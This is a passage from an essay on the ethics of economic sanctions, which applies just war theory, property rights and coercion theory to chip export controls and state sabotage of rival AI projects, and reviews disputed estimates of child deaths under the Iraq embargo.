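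The objections to holding a population hostage can still apply when the threat is poverty instead of death. Under the usual theory of sanctions, people feel the loss, blame their government and push it to change course. The sociologist Johan Galtung called the result "political disintegration" and warned that it might take exceptionally severe hardship. The population is therefore still an instrument, much like the babies tied to car bumpers in Ramsey's analogy. In a dictatorship, people must also risk protesting. And they still suffer for a decision they did not make. In Public Ethics Radio's *Joy Gordon on Iraq Sanctions* (2010), Gordon gave this as the reason that sanctions raise such a serious issue of justice.

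The milder threat is worse in one respect, because people whose livelihoods are threatened have more reason to expect the threat to be carried out. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes Walzer's reluctant defense of the nuclear threat, that carrying it out would be "so terrible that the threat seems in comparison to be morally defensible". Governments feel much less horror at economic harm, so they inflict it often. By Winkler's count, the United States used sanctions more than seventy times in eight years during the 1990s. No nuclear power has ever carried out its nuclear threat against another.

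However, Gordon's Kantian argument doesn't apply to every threat. David Baldwin, a scholar of economic statecraft, observed that a government may give way to sanctions that barely harm its economy because it fears disgrace or suspects that war will follow. Denial doesn't depend on the population's suffering either.

### Counting the harm

Utilitarians judge an act by whether it leads to less total harm than the alternatives. Gordon would accept collective sanctions on this ground only if they caused less harm overall, and less harm to the sanctioned population, than the aggression or abuses they were meant to prevent. A strict utilitarian would drop the second condition, because it doesn't matter on that view who is harmed. Gordon thinks sanctions rarely meet the standard, because they must do considerable human damage to have much economic effect, and even then they seldom achieve their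 aim.

The best-known study, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that sanctions contributed to compliance in about a third of cases. Robert Pape reexamined the same 115 cases and argued that something else, such as military force, could explain most of the apparent successes. He credited sanctions alone in fewer than 5 percent of the cases. Gordon adds that foreign pressure often leads people to rally behind their government, as Italians did behind Mussolini when the League of Nations imposed sanctions in 1935.

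Christian Barry, who interviewed Gordon for Public Ethics Radio, objected that these figures may miss the main benefit of sanctions. Governments may behave better because they know that sanctions are possible, just as criminal law deters people who are never prosecuted. Gordon answered that criminal courts mostly punish the guilty, while sanctions nearly always harm the innocent. Her answer is about fairness and doesn't address Barry's objection, because a threat that works produces no sanctions to count. Lopez likewise suggests in *More Ethical than Not* that Gordon defines success too narrowly.

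Gordon's utilitarian argument is the easiest of the three to resist in the case of AI. If a superintelligence might kill or subjugate most of humanity, even a 5 percent chance of preventing that would justify a great deal of poverty. But the calculation must also include the chance that the danger is imaginary and the chance that pressure makes things worse, for instance by leading the rival to hurry or hide its work.

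### Protecting basic needs

Christiansen and Powers thought collective sanctions could be acceptable if they did not violate people's basic rights. In their view, a government could temporarily make a population's daily life worse to restore the more basic rights of others, so long as it did not endanger survival or severely damage health. They compared war to the death penalty and sanctions to a court seizing someone's assets.

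Gordon replies that the comparison assumes the person has plenty of assets. She imagines a court that seizes $1,000 from somebody with $50,000 in stocks and an income of $80,000, who will be annoyed and perhaps give up a few luxuries. If the court seizes the same sum from a poor family, they may lose their heating for the winter, the car they need to get to work, or the deposit that would have got them out of a homeless shelter. Economic harms therefore differ in kind, and they can shorten people's lives without killing anyone outright.

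This doesn't refute Christiansen and Powers, because their condition forbids taking the family's heating, but it is hard to get governments to keep to that condition. The Iraq embargo exempted medicine, and food in "humanitarian circumstances". According to Gordon, American officials at first took this phrase to mean something like an advanced state of famine, although Iraq had been importing two-thirds of its food. Any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could block a shipment. The Nation's *Sanctions as Siege Warfare* describes a British medical supplier that had to wait three to four weeks for a license just to negotiate a sale, then up to twenty weeks for another to deliver the goods. By then the Iraqi currency might have fallen so far that the buyer could no longer afford the order.

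Rules have improved since then, but Millar and Tilahun (2026), in *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion*, find that exemptions still work badly. Licensing is slow, and banks and shipping companies often pull out of permitted trade because they fear penalties. Millar, who helped Lopez design smarter sanctions for Iraq in 2001, now thinks sanctions increasingly resemble "forms of economic siege". He and Tilahun want a treaty that restrains sanctions without abolishing them.

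Exemptions also weaken the pressure. Gordon remarks in a note to *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* that if exemptions allowed enough economic activity to avoid mass unemployment, only a partial embargo would remain. Defenders of targeted sanctions might be happy with that, since it is a problem only for a government that needs the population to suffer.

### What black South Africans wanted

Christiansen and Powers also argued that a population may consent to sanctions, as in South Africa under apartheid, and that harming it then does not violate its rights. Gordon agrees that consent made a difference there, but denies that it justifies sanctions elsewhere, any more than a boxer's agreement to a fight justifies hitting people who have not agreed.

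The request for economic pressure came from inside South Africa. Albert Luthuli, president of the African National Congress (ANC), signed an appeal for a British boycott with Naicker, an Indian political leader, and Brown, a white one. They wrote that a boycott could show the authorities that they must "either mend their ways or suffer for them". The British Anti-Apartheid Movement based its boycott campaigns on this statement for the next 35 years, according to the Boycott Movement's *Appeal from Chief Luthuli* (1960). But leaders can't consent for everyone, and it is harder to establish what ordinary black South Africans wanted.

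The most informative poll came in August and September 1987, when the Community Agency for Social Enquiry questioned 800 urban and rural black South Africans. The Mail & Guardian's *Blacks do back sanctions, warns survey* (1987) reports that 46 percent wanted sanctions until the government met a list of conditions, including the end of apartheid. Another 21 percent wanted them until the government gave up power, and 26 percent opposed them. The interviewers then asked about sanctions that would put black people out of work. Only 14 percent supported sanctions however many jobs were lost, 26 percent would accept some job losses but not many, and 60 percent would accept none.

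The wording may have inflated support for sanctions. Each answer named its political backers, so opposing sanctions meant siding with President P. W. Botha. Lawrence Schlemmer, a sociologist who had run his own surveys, said he was surprised that as many as 26 percent chose that answer. The agency's director replied that people needed to know where the parties stood. Earlier surveys of black workers had found that about three-quarters opposed trade sanctions and disinvestment, according to The Black Sash (1985), the magazine of an anti-apartheid women's group, and *Surveys canvass Black opinion*.

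Opponents of sanctions emphasized a review of six polls, conducted by the Investor Responsibility Research Center in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Black Jobs Equal Black Progress* reports that the review found support never exceeded 26 percent once people weighed sanctions against unemployment. That figure seems to count only the firmest supporters, since 40 percent in the 1987 poll would have accepted at least some job losses. The review also found that many more people might have backed sanctions if they had believed that black workers would keep their jobs, according to *Most Blacks Not in Favour of Sanctions*, an article that favors the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who opposed sanctions. Many trade unionists wanted decisive sanctions imposed all at once instead of years of piecemeal measures that hurt their members.

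So most black South Africans probably supported sanctions in principle, but most probably did not agree to the harm that came with them. If consent was this doubtful in the standard case, it will seldom be clear in others. Consent is even less likely when a state sabotages a rival's AI project, because the state acts mainly to protect itself, whereas the sanctions on South Africa were meant to benefit the people they hurt most. The rival's citizens might also be safer without a dangerous project, but wanting safer AI does not mean consenting to an attack by a foreign government.

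### Iraq and an AI power

Gordon accepts that Iraq was unusually vulnerable. It depended on imported food, and the embargo prevented it from repairing infrastructure that the 1991 war had badly damaged. Richer countries have coped much better with economic pressure. When the United States stopped selling grain to the Soviet Union in 1980, the Soviets bought it from Canada and Argentina at a higher price. Gordon judged the Arab oil boycott of the 1970s an inconvenience to Americans, but not a disaster. Losing an unfinished AI model would not leave people in the United States or China hungry. By Gordon's distinction between losing conveniences and losing the means to meet basic needs, most of the immediate losses would be losses of convenience.

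But the poor family in her example lives in a rich country. National wealth protects people only if it reaches them, and a recession that makes one household skip a vacation may force another out of its home. The danger would be greater in a country that relied on the threatened chips to run its hospitals, power grid and welfare payments. Chips could also be harder to replace than grain, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

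Her claim that leaders protect themselves applies well here. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions* observes that targeted sanctions also tend to hurt marginalized groups while elites stay insulated. A government that lost a third of its computing power would have to ration the rest. It would probably supply its army and its most important AI project first, and leave small businesses and local clinics to manage with what remained. Gordon calls such harm "counter-discriminate" because it falls hardest on the people least responsible. The attack would also be self-defeating, since the project the attacker feared would be among the last to suffer.

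The Iraq embargo also shows how the definition of a dangerous good can expand. Electricity, water, roads and telecommunications do have military uses, and American officials blocked equipment for all of them on those grounds. Almost anything in an AI economy could come under a similar definition, because the chips and power plants that support a bid for superintelligence also support everything else. Gordon insisted that the target state must have committed an actual offense, not just be capable of one. She pointed out that any country that makes pesticides has the means to make chemical weapons. Similarly, any country with enough data centers has some of the means to attempt superintelligence.

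Her argument therefore applies much more to some steps of the MAIM escalation ladder than to others. It has little force against the sabotage of a single training run, which doesn't depend on anyone suffering, but nearly full force against a threat to ports, refineries or a national grid, where the loss is supposed to make the rival give up the project. Export controls on chips are closer to sabotage if they are meant to keep chips out of a particular project, and closer to a siege if they are meant to hold back a whole economy.

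Russia is the nearest test so far of collective pressure on a large industrial country. In *Russia, Ukraine, and the Demise of Smart Sanctions* (2022), written less than a month after the invasion, Gordon asked whether a nation of 150 million people might "be reduced to destitution and chaos" in the name of peace. But Russia's economy shrank only slightly that year and grew in the next two. She also observed that the country imposing sanctions has usually been far larger than its target. In 80 percent of cases over the last century, its economy was more than ten times as large, so it had little to fear from a long campaign. Neither the United States nor China has that advantage over the other. Each could answer an attack on its economy in kind, which would put the people of both countries at risk.

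## The case that refusing trade and destroying property are different acts

Some philosophers think Gordon, Pierce and Winkler are wrong to judge sanctions by the rules of war. War consists of bombing, shooting and stabbing people, which everyone has a strong duty not to do, while sanctions consist of refusing to buy or sell, and nobody has a comparable duty to trade. On this view, the kind of act matters more than the kind of harm. A state may need only a modest reason to refuse to sell chips to a rival, but it needs a very strong one to destroy the rival's chips, even if the rival ends up with the same number either way.

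### The argument from property rights

The simplest version of this argument is more common in conversation than in print. It holds that people own their goods and money, so they may refuse to trade them at all, and therefore may refuse for any reason or set any terms. On this view, states have the same rights and sanctions are just a refusal to trade, so a state may always impose them, whatever the consequences.

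One problem with the argument is that the state usually doesn't own the goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sanctions are laws a government imposes on its own citizens, who face penalties if they keep trading. If owners had an absolute right to sell, most sanctions would violate it. A defender can repair the argument by supposing that all the citizens want to stop trading and that their government only organizes them.

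The repaired argument still fails because its premises are false. Owners are not always free to sell or refuse as they choose. Nobody may sell a gun to a customer who is planning a murder, and the owner of the only well in a desert may not turn away someone dying of thirst. Even when people may refuse to sell at all, they may not refuse for any reason they like. A car owner may keep the car, but may not offer it to anybody except black buyers.

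The most interesting flaw in this argument concerns people who act together. Suppose snow has cut off a village for the winter, and one villager refuses to sell food to an enemy who lives there. This is arguably permissible, since the enemy can buy from somebody else. The villager then persuades everyone else to refuse too, and the enemy starves. Each refusal looks just like the first, but together they kill him, and all the villagers have done wrong.

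The village example shows that refusing to trade can be as deadly as an attack. A food embargo on a whole country is the same thing on a larger scale, so someone who holds the third position can condemn the Iraq embargo as firmly as Gordon does. But the refusals were wrong because the man needed food and could not get it anywhere else, while burning down his barn would have been wrong even if every neighbor had been happy to feed him.

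### Where the rules of war go astray

If refusing to trade is a different kind of act, rules designed for killing may give strange results when philosophers apply them to sanctions. Just war theory forbids a war that has no reasonable chance of success. Suppose a country threatens a neighbor that sells it weapons. If the country could easily buy them elsewhere, an embargo would probably achieve nothing, so the rule would require the neighbor to go on arming its enemy. Yet the neighbor could stop selling to the enemy if another customer offered a better price, because it would then be acting for profit and not to weaken the enemy. The same rule would require the United States to keep selling chips to a rival it feared once the rival could make enough of its own.

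The rules also allow only a legitimate authority, normally a government, to go to war. If the same requirement applied to refusing trade, shoppers who boycotted South African fruit under apartheid would have acted wrongly, since no government had authorized them.

The difference in timing matters most for AI. Orthodox just war theory allows force against an attack that has begun or is imminent, but not against one that might come in a few years. Nobody may shoot a person who has only talked about buying a gun and using it, but a shopkeeper may refuse to sell that person the gun, and a friend may refuse to lend the money. A rival's AI project is easiest to stop in its early stages, when the evidence that it is dangerous is weakest. A state can reasonably withhold chips on weak evidence, but it can't reasonably bomb a data center on the same evidence. Covert sabotage falls between the two,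 like breaking a gun that someone already owns.

*Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024) still applies the rules of war to sanctions on particular individuals and on goods that help a government violate human rights. It concludes that these sanctions satisfy discrimination and proportionality, but that there is too little evidence to say whether they have a good chance of success. Anyone who strictly requires a good chance of success could not approve even these narrow sanctions, which is the same difficulty that the arms embargo raised.

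### Threats, offers and baselines

States can also use trade to make threats. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline used to judge whether a person is harmed, threatened or merely not helped. Nozick illustrates this in "Coercion" (1969) with a drug addict. If the addict's dealer has just been arrested, and a stranger promises to supply drugs if the addict beats somebody up, the stranger is making an offer. If the addict's regular dealer refuses to go on selling unless the addict beats somebody up, the dealer is making a threat. The exchange is the same, but the addict had been counting on the dealer and had no reason to expect anything from the stranger.

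Nozick also considered what people morally ought to expect, and Alan Wertheimer made this the main test for telling threats from offers in *Coercion* (1987). A doctor who will treat a patient for the usual fee makes an offer, because the patient has no right to free treatment. Someone who will rescue a drowning stranger only for $10,000 makes a threat, at least if there is a duty to rescue.

The two tests can give different results for chips. A government that cut off a long-standing supply until a rival abandoned an AI project would be acting like the regular dealer, but by Wertheimer's test it would be threatening the rival only if the rival had a right to the chips. Threatening to destroy a data center counts as a threat on both tests, because its owners expect to keep it and have a right to keep it, unless the project inside is dangerous enough to justify self-defense. Both tests are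 harder to apply to growth that a country merely expected.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has never settled on how much to sell. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its presumption that it would deny licenses for the H200, a powerful processor made by the American company Nvidia, and for similar chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that officials now treat applications more favorably if they meet conditions, including tests by an independent American laboratory. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped to China from other countries. The H200s also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts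 H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

US officials approved exports of 879,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship, according to congressional committee figures reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although both companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing. Beijing also let in only limited numbers while Chinese-made chips took over the market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

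The United States tightened its controls again in November 2026. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. The chips covered by the January policy must each score below 21,000 on this measure, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. About 570 of the most powerful of these chips would reach the threshold, a small number for a modern data center.

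Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen two days later, but the dispute over chips remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

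These controls are mostly refusals to trade. They have not taken away chips that anyone in China already owned. They also do not make supplies conditional on China abandoning a project, so they resemble a shopkeeper's refusal to arm a customer who seems dangerous more than the regular dealer's ultimatum. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule simply as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits. AI deterrence would add an ultimatum that the rival stop its project or lose its supply.

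The controls are hard to defend as an emergency measure when the government approves hundreds of thousands of chips and taxes the sales, since it evidently doesn't regard every chip as a mortal danger. But the third position requires only that the refusal not leave people without something they badly need, whether or not there is an emergency. So far, China's losses are much less severe than the starving villager's.

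Sellers have a complaint too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200 in China. If nobody has a duty to trade, Nvidia may refuse a Chinese customer, but it doesn't follow that Washington may forbid a sale that both buyer and seller want.

### Fabre and the right to trade

The philosopher Cécile Fabre takes that complaint seriously in *Economic Statecraft* (2018). She argues that people have human rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life, including a presumptive right to trade with one another, even across borders. Sanctions interfere with the rights of willing buyers and sellers, so a government must always justify them.

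Fabre justifies sanctions as a way to protect human rights. A company that sells oil or weapons to a government that is killing its own citizens contributes to the killing, and has no valid complaint if another government stops the sale. A company that sells luxury goods to such a government contributes less directly but still profits from an injustice. The same reasoning can justify restrictions on foreign companies whose trade supports the abuses. Sanctions must also be necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective. Because governments often can't predict the effects of sanctions, and wrongfully harming people is generally worse than wrongfully allowing harm, Fabre prefers very narrow sanctions against those who clearly contribute to violations.

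This caution applies to continuing trade as well as to stopping it. A government that lets trade continue takes part in it by enforcing the contracts and recognizing the other regime as the rightful owner of whatever it sells, so it may be contributing to abuses. Similarly, a chip exporter's government could hurt innocent people by blocking sales, or it could allow sales that supply a project that goes on to hurt others.

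Fabre's account suggests a better justification for the arms embargo that was unlikely to work. The neighbor should stop selling weapons to avoid taking part in the attack, even if it cannot prevent it. A state could refuse to supply a project to subjugate other nations for the same reason. But wanting to stay richer than a rival has nothing to do with protecting human rights, so controls meant to slow China's whole economy would be much harder to justify on her account than on the simple view that nobody has a duty to trade.

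### Destroying what a rival owns

A state that sabotages or bombs a data center can't excuse the attack by saying that it was free not to trade. It has broken something that other people built or paid for, and possibly killed some of them. To justify that, it would have to meet the conditions for self-defense.

Engineers who are refused chips keep everything they have and can look for another supplier or design their own, whereas destroying their chips takes something that was theirs. Gordon and other critics of sanctions would object that the distinction means little to the people who suffer. If a rival's project falls a year behind, its engineers may not care whether they lacked chips or somebody corrupted the training run. But the distinction also matters to relations between countries. They can live side by side while each chooses its trading partners, but could hardly do so if each were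 free to break the others' machines whenever it felt threatened.

Corrupting one training run might set a rival back a few months, while withholding chips for a decade might deprive it of much of its future growth. Yet the third position makes the sabotage harder to justify. That seems acceptable when the losses are of roughly similar size, but not when the refusal would be ruinous, as the village example shows. The kind of act determines how much justification a state needs at the outset, but the amount of harm can still outweigh it.

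### Switches, allies and monopolies

Some ways of restricting chips fall between refusing trade and destroying property. For example, a manufacturer could build a hidden switch into its chips and use it to disable them after the sale. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged security risks in one of its chips, and the company replied that its products contained no kill switches. Permanently disabling a chip that a buyer owns is much the same as breaking it. Disabling it temporarily resembles freezing a bank account, which governments call a sanction although it goes further than refusing to trade.

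The answer would change if the contract disclosed the switch and said when the seller would use it, because the buyer would then have bought something closer to a lease. Similarly, a cloud company that stops renting out computing power is declining further business. But it should give any hospitals it serves time to move, just as a surgeon may turn down a patient but may not walk out halfway through the operation. The November rule gives existing data centers 90 days to obtain a license.

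That rule also shows how a refusal can spread to other countries. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers later resales and changes of use, even if the current owner wasn't involved in the original purchase. A Malaysian company that already owns American chips may therefore need Washington's permission to rent a large number of them to a Chinese customer. The United States is restricting what foreigners can do with their own property. Existing data centers that don't comply may "face future export restrictions", so the penalty is another refusal to trade.

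Washington has also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, much as the villager went from door to door. Asking others to join a justified boycott is not wrong, and an ally that shares the fear of a dangerous AI project may be glad to help. Threatening to cut off the ally's own chips is harder to defend, because a right to refuse trade does not include a right to attach any condition one likes to it. Each supplier that joins leaves the target with fewer alternatives, so the state organizing the boycott becomes more responsible for what happens to the target country's people.

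A single dominant supplier can have the same effect without persuading anybody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like. But he thought a researcher who makes a new drug from readily available materials may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if the researcher had never made it. Advanced chips are more like the drug, since their makers designed them rather than fencing off a natural resource.

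Nozick's view that the inventor of a drug may refuse to sell it would strike many people as too harsh if patients were dying without it. It also doesn't account for people who have come to depend on an invention. If essential services already ran on one supplier's chips, refusing to replace broken ones could be as dangerous as withholding water. A company supplying chips for unfinished AI projects has much more freedom to refuse, especially if the customer can make chips domestically.

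### How international law draws the line

International law makes a similar distinction. Lawyers use the term retorsion for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. Prohibited intervention means coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The use of force is the most serious category. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization.

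The International Court of Justice dealt with all three categories in 1986, when it ruled on American actions against Nicaragua. It held that laying mines in Nicaraguan harbors was a use of force, and that funding the rebels was an unlawful intervention but not in itself a use of force. It did not regard the American trade embargo as a breach of the rule against intervention, because a state may stop trading when it wishes unless a treaty or other legal obligation requires it to continue. But the embargo did violate a treaty of friendship that the two countries had signed in 1956.

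Chip controls are unfriendly acts, but they are probably lawful unless they break a trade agreement. China challenged the American controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The organization's rules limit export bans but make an exception for security, and governments disagree about how far that exception extends.

Bombing a data center would clearly be a use of force, and a cyberattack that physically wrecked its equipment probably would be too. The UN Charter also forbids threats of force, so a state could break the law just by publicly threatening such a strike. Corrupting a training run without damaging any machines is harder to classify. It might be a prohibited intervention, but that requires coercion, and lawyers disagree about whether sabotage can coerce a state that never notices it.

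## How many civilians died under the sanctions on Iraq

Estimates of how many young children died because of war and sanctions in Iraq after 1990 range from very few to nearly 900,000. Tim Dyson, a demographer at the London School of Economics, has defended estimates at both ends of that range, eleven years apart. Critics of economic pressure often cite the Iraq embargo to show that such pressure can kill as many people as bombs, so it matters which estimate is closer to the truth.

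### The embargo, the war and Oil-for-Food

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, and the Security Council imposed the embargo four days later. Iraq paid for its imported food by selling oil, which made up about two-thirds of the economy and funded almost all of the government's budget. The government began rationing food in September. Before the embargo, about 3,300 calories a day were available for each Iraqi. The ration supplied about 1,300 in 1991 and about 1,100 in 1995, according to rough figures that Dyson reproduces in *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* (2006). Each person may have got another 500 from the market.

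An American-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to expel Iraq from Kuwait. It dropped 90,000 tons of bombs in 43 days and destroyed 18 of Iraq's 20 power plants, according to The Nation's *A Hard Look at Iraq Sanctions*. The bombing also disabled water pumps and sewage systems, and untreated sewage flowed into rivers that people drank from. After the ceasefire, Saddam Hussein's army put down uprisings in the south and north, and almost two million people fled toward the borders. Iraqi forces later withdrew from three Kurdish provinces in the north, which then governed themselves but remained under the international sanctions.

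These events make it very hard to say how many people the sanctions killed. A child who died of dysentery in 1992 might have died because bombs had wrecked the local pumping station, because the embargo kept out spare parts, or because the government spent its money on other things. The economist Michael Spagat points out in *Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (2010) that nothing in Iraq resembled a controlled experiment that could isolate the effect of sanctions.

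In 1991, UN officials proposed that Iraq sell some oil and use the money to buy food and medicine through an account under UN control. Iraq refused, calling the plan a violation of its sovereignty. In April 1995 the Security Council approved a larger version, the Oil-for-Food Programme. Iraq refused again before consenting in 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997, more than six years after the embargo began. The program eventually handled over $64 billion in oil sales, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*.

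Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the UN's inquiry into the program. A working group of eight researchers studied its effects on ordinary Iraqis, and the Volcker Committee (2005) published their summary. They estimated that food supplies had fallen below 2,000 calories per person per day by 1994 or 1995 and rose to between 2,500 and 3,000 once deliveries began. Their clearest evidence of harm was the rate of stunting, in which poor diet and repeated illness leave a child too short for their age. In the center and south, the share of young children with stunting rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996, then fell to about 22 percent by 1999.

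Both the Iraqi government and members of the Security Council's sanctions committee obstructed the oil-for-food program. In August 1999 committee members were holding up orders worth about $500 million, many of them for electricity, water and sanitation, according to MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. The Iraqi government sometimes stopped selling oil in protest, and it collected about $1.8 billion in secret surcharges and kickbacks from the companies it traded with.

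### How a survey counts dead children

Iraq's records of births and deaths in the 1990s were too patchy to calculate child mortality from, so researchers relied on birth histories. Interviewers visit a random sample of households and ask the women aged 15 to 49 to list every child they have borne, with the date of each birth and of any death. Researchers sort the births and deaths by year and estimate how many of every 1,000 children born alive die before their fifth birthday. They can therefore use a survey from 1999 to estimate the death rate for 1985.

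The method has known weaknesses. Mothers may forget a child who died long ago, or prefer not to mention one. The interviews also miss the deaths of children whose mothers have died. In a dictatorship, people may tell an interviewer what they think the government wants to hear.

To estimate excess deaths, researchers must assume how many children would have died without war or sanctions, which even a perfect survey could not measure. They subtract this expected death rate from the observed rate and multiply the difference by the number of births. Dyson estimates that Iraqi women had about 11.7 million babies between 1991 and 2003, so changing the expected rate by one death per 1,000 births changes the estimated toll by nearly 12,000.

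In 2006 Dyson believed that the actual rate had averaged between 114 and 125 per 1,000 in those years. He calculated the excess under three assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

| Assumed trend without war and sanctions | Assumed deaths per 1,000 births by 2001–03 | Excess child deaths, 1991–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The rate stays where it was in the late 1980s | 62 | 668,000 |
| The rate falls at a pace midway between the other two | 49 | 773,000 |
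| The rate keeps falling at its long-run pace since 1960 | 36 | 878,000 |

Dyson thought that a constant rate was too pessimistic, since child mortality had fallen in every neighboring country. But a steep decline was probably too optimistic, because Iraq's progress had slowed during its war with Iran in the 1980s. The choice of trend alone changes the estimate by 210,000 deaths, and an error in the observed rate could change it even more.

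### The Baghdad survey and its withdrawal

The International Study Team, an independent group of researchers, carried out the first large survey after the war. In August and September 1991 the team surveyed 9,034 households in every region of Iraq, according to CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis 1991*. Most of the interviewers were Jordanian university students, and the Iraqi government did not control their work. The team estimated that child mortality had risen from 43 per 1,000 in the years before the war to 128 in the first eight months of 1991, which implied about 46,900 excess deaths.

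That number is high for eight months, but those months included the bombing, the uprisings and the flight of refugees. The increase was greatest in the Kurdish north, where much of the fighting and flight took place. The estimate was also based on only 768 deaths, and the team did not know when many of those children had died. It therefore provides little evidence about the embargo's effects in later years.

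In 1995 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Iraqi research institute surveyed families in Baghdad, using interviewers supplied by an Iraqi ministry. The researchers reported that child mortality had risen from about 41 per 1,000 before the embargo to 198 after it began. Two of them, Sarah Zaidi and Mary Fawzi, wrote to the medical journal *The Lancet* that 567,000 Iraqi children had died because of the sanctions. They reached that figure by assuming that the rest of the country had fared as badly as Baghdad and that sanctions had caused the whole increase.

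In 1996 Zaidi checked the results by sending teams back to 20 of the survey's 64 clusters of households. This time each team included an international supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer as well as Iraqi staff. They confirmed only nine of the deaths that families had apparently reported the year before and could not confirm 65. They also found nine deaths that the first survey had missed. The new estimate of the death rate was 38 per 1,000, slightly below the first survey's rate for the years before the embargo.

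Zaidi returned in 1997 to question 26 women who had changed their accounts. Nine again said that a child had died, and 13 repeated that none had. The other four cases were miscarriages or stillbirths. In a second letter to *The Lancet*, Zaidi partly retracted the original finding and suggested that the truth lay between the two surveys' results. She later told Spagat that some Iraqi interviewers had probably recorded deaths that never happened or that fell outside the study period.

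Newspapers and television had covered the first letter widely, but The Nation reports that the press ignored the second. By then campaigners were using the figure. *Unsanctioned Suffering*, a 1996 report by the Center for Economic and Social Rights, attributed more than 500,000 child deaths since the start of the embargo to malnutrition and disease.

### Albright's answer

On May 12, 1996, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the United Nations. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, said she had heard that half a million children had died, more than had died at Hiroshima, and asked whether the price was worth it. Albright called it a very hard choice but answered, "we think the price is worth it."

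Albright later regretted not challenging the premise of the question. The number came from the Baghdad survey, and Zaidi would not publish her doubts about it for another seventeen months. But in her answer, Albright defended the policy as if the figure were true, without questioning it or blaming Saddam Hussein for the deaths.

### The UNICEF survey of 1999

The number soon reappeared, apparently backed by much better evidence. In early 1999 UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, ran two parallel surveys. Interviewers questioned 23,105 women in the center and south, in cooperation with Saddam Hussein's government, and 14,035 in the Kurdish north, in cooperation with the local authorities.

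The organizers knew how controversial the subject was, so they took care. The interviewers, mostly young doctors, asked about little besides births and deaths, and wrote in ballpoint pen so that nobody could change an answer without leaving a trace. An independent panel reviewed the data and found no problems. Mohamed Ali and Iqbal Shah reported in *Sanctions and childhood mortality in Iraq* (2000) that child mortality in the center and south had risen from 56 per 1,000 in 1984 to 1989 to 131 in 1994 to 1999, while in the north it had fallen from 80 to 72.

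UNICEF's executive director said that there would have been half a million fewer child deaths between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Ali and colleagues later calculated that there would have been about 400,000 fewer if mortality had stayed at its late-1980s level.

A US State Department spokesman said that mortality had fallen in northern Iraq because the UN ran Oil-for-Food there, and had risen elsewhere because the Iraqi government failed to deliver aid. UNICEF answered that the program was too new to have had much effect. The north had other advantages. Its roughly 3.5 million people received about two-thirds of international aid to Iraq between 1991 and 1996, according to MERIP. The region also had nearly half of Iraq's productive arable land on 9 percent of the country's territory, according to a UN report cited by CASI, a British campaign against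 the sanctions.

Spagat doubts that these advantages could explain such a large difference. About a fifth of the people in the north had lost their homes, compared with 0.3 percent in the rest of the country, and child mortality there had been higher for many years before the war. He also finds it odd that mortality in the center and south kept rising until 1998, even after food deliveries had begun.

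Richard Garfield, a public health specialist at Columbia University, had tried to estimate the toll without a new mortality survey. In *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), he reviewed 22 field studies and used a statistical model to predict death rates from information on nutrition, water quality and literacy. The model gave a death rate of at least 80 per 1,000 for 1996, according to a summary on ReliefWeb, and he put the most likely number of excess child deaths at 227,000 up to March 1998. That is close to the figure of more than two hundred thousand that Gordon used. After the UNICEF results appeared, Garfield raised his estimate to about 350,000 through 2000. The revision depended partly on UNICEF's data, so it could not confirm them.

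Nearly all of this research concerns children under five. The main figures for everyone else come from Iraq's Ministry of Health, and UNICEF printed them in *Situation Analysis of Children and Women in Iraq* (1997). The ministry reported that deaths of people over five rose from 20,000 in 1989 to 81,000 in 1994, and that deaths of younger children rose from 7,000 to 53,000. But the figures for 1989 can't be right, because Dyson's estimates imply more than 46,000 child deaths a year in the late 1980s, and the ministry had missed most of them. Much of the reported increase could reflect more complete counting or made-up numbers. Nobody has a good estimate of how many older children and adults died because of the sanctions.

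### A census and a demographer's change of mind
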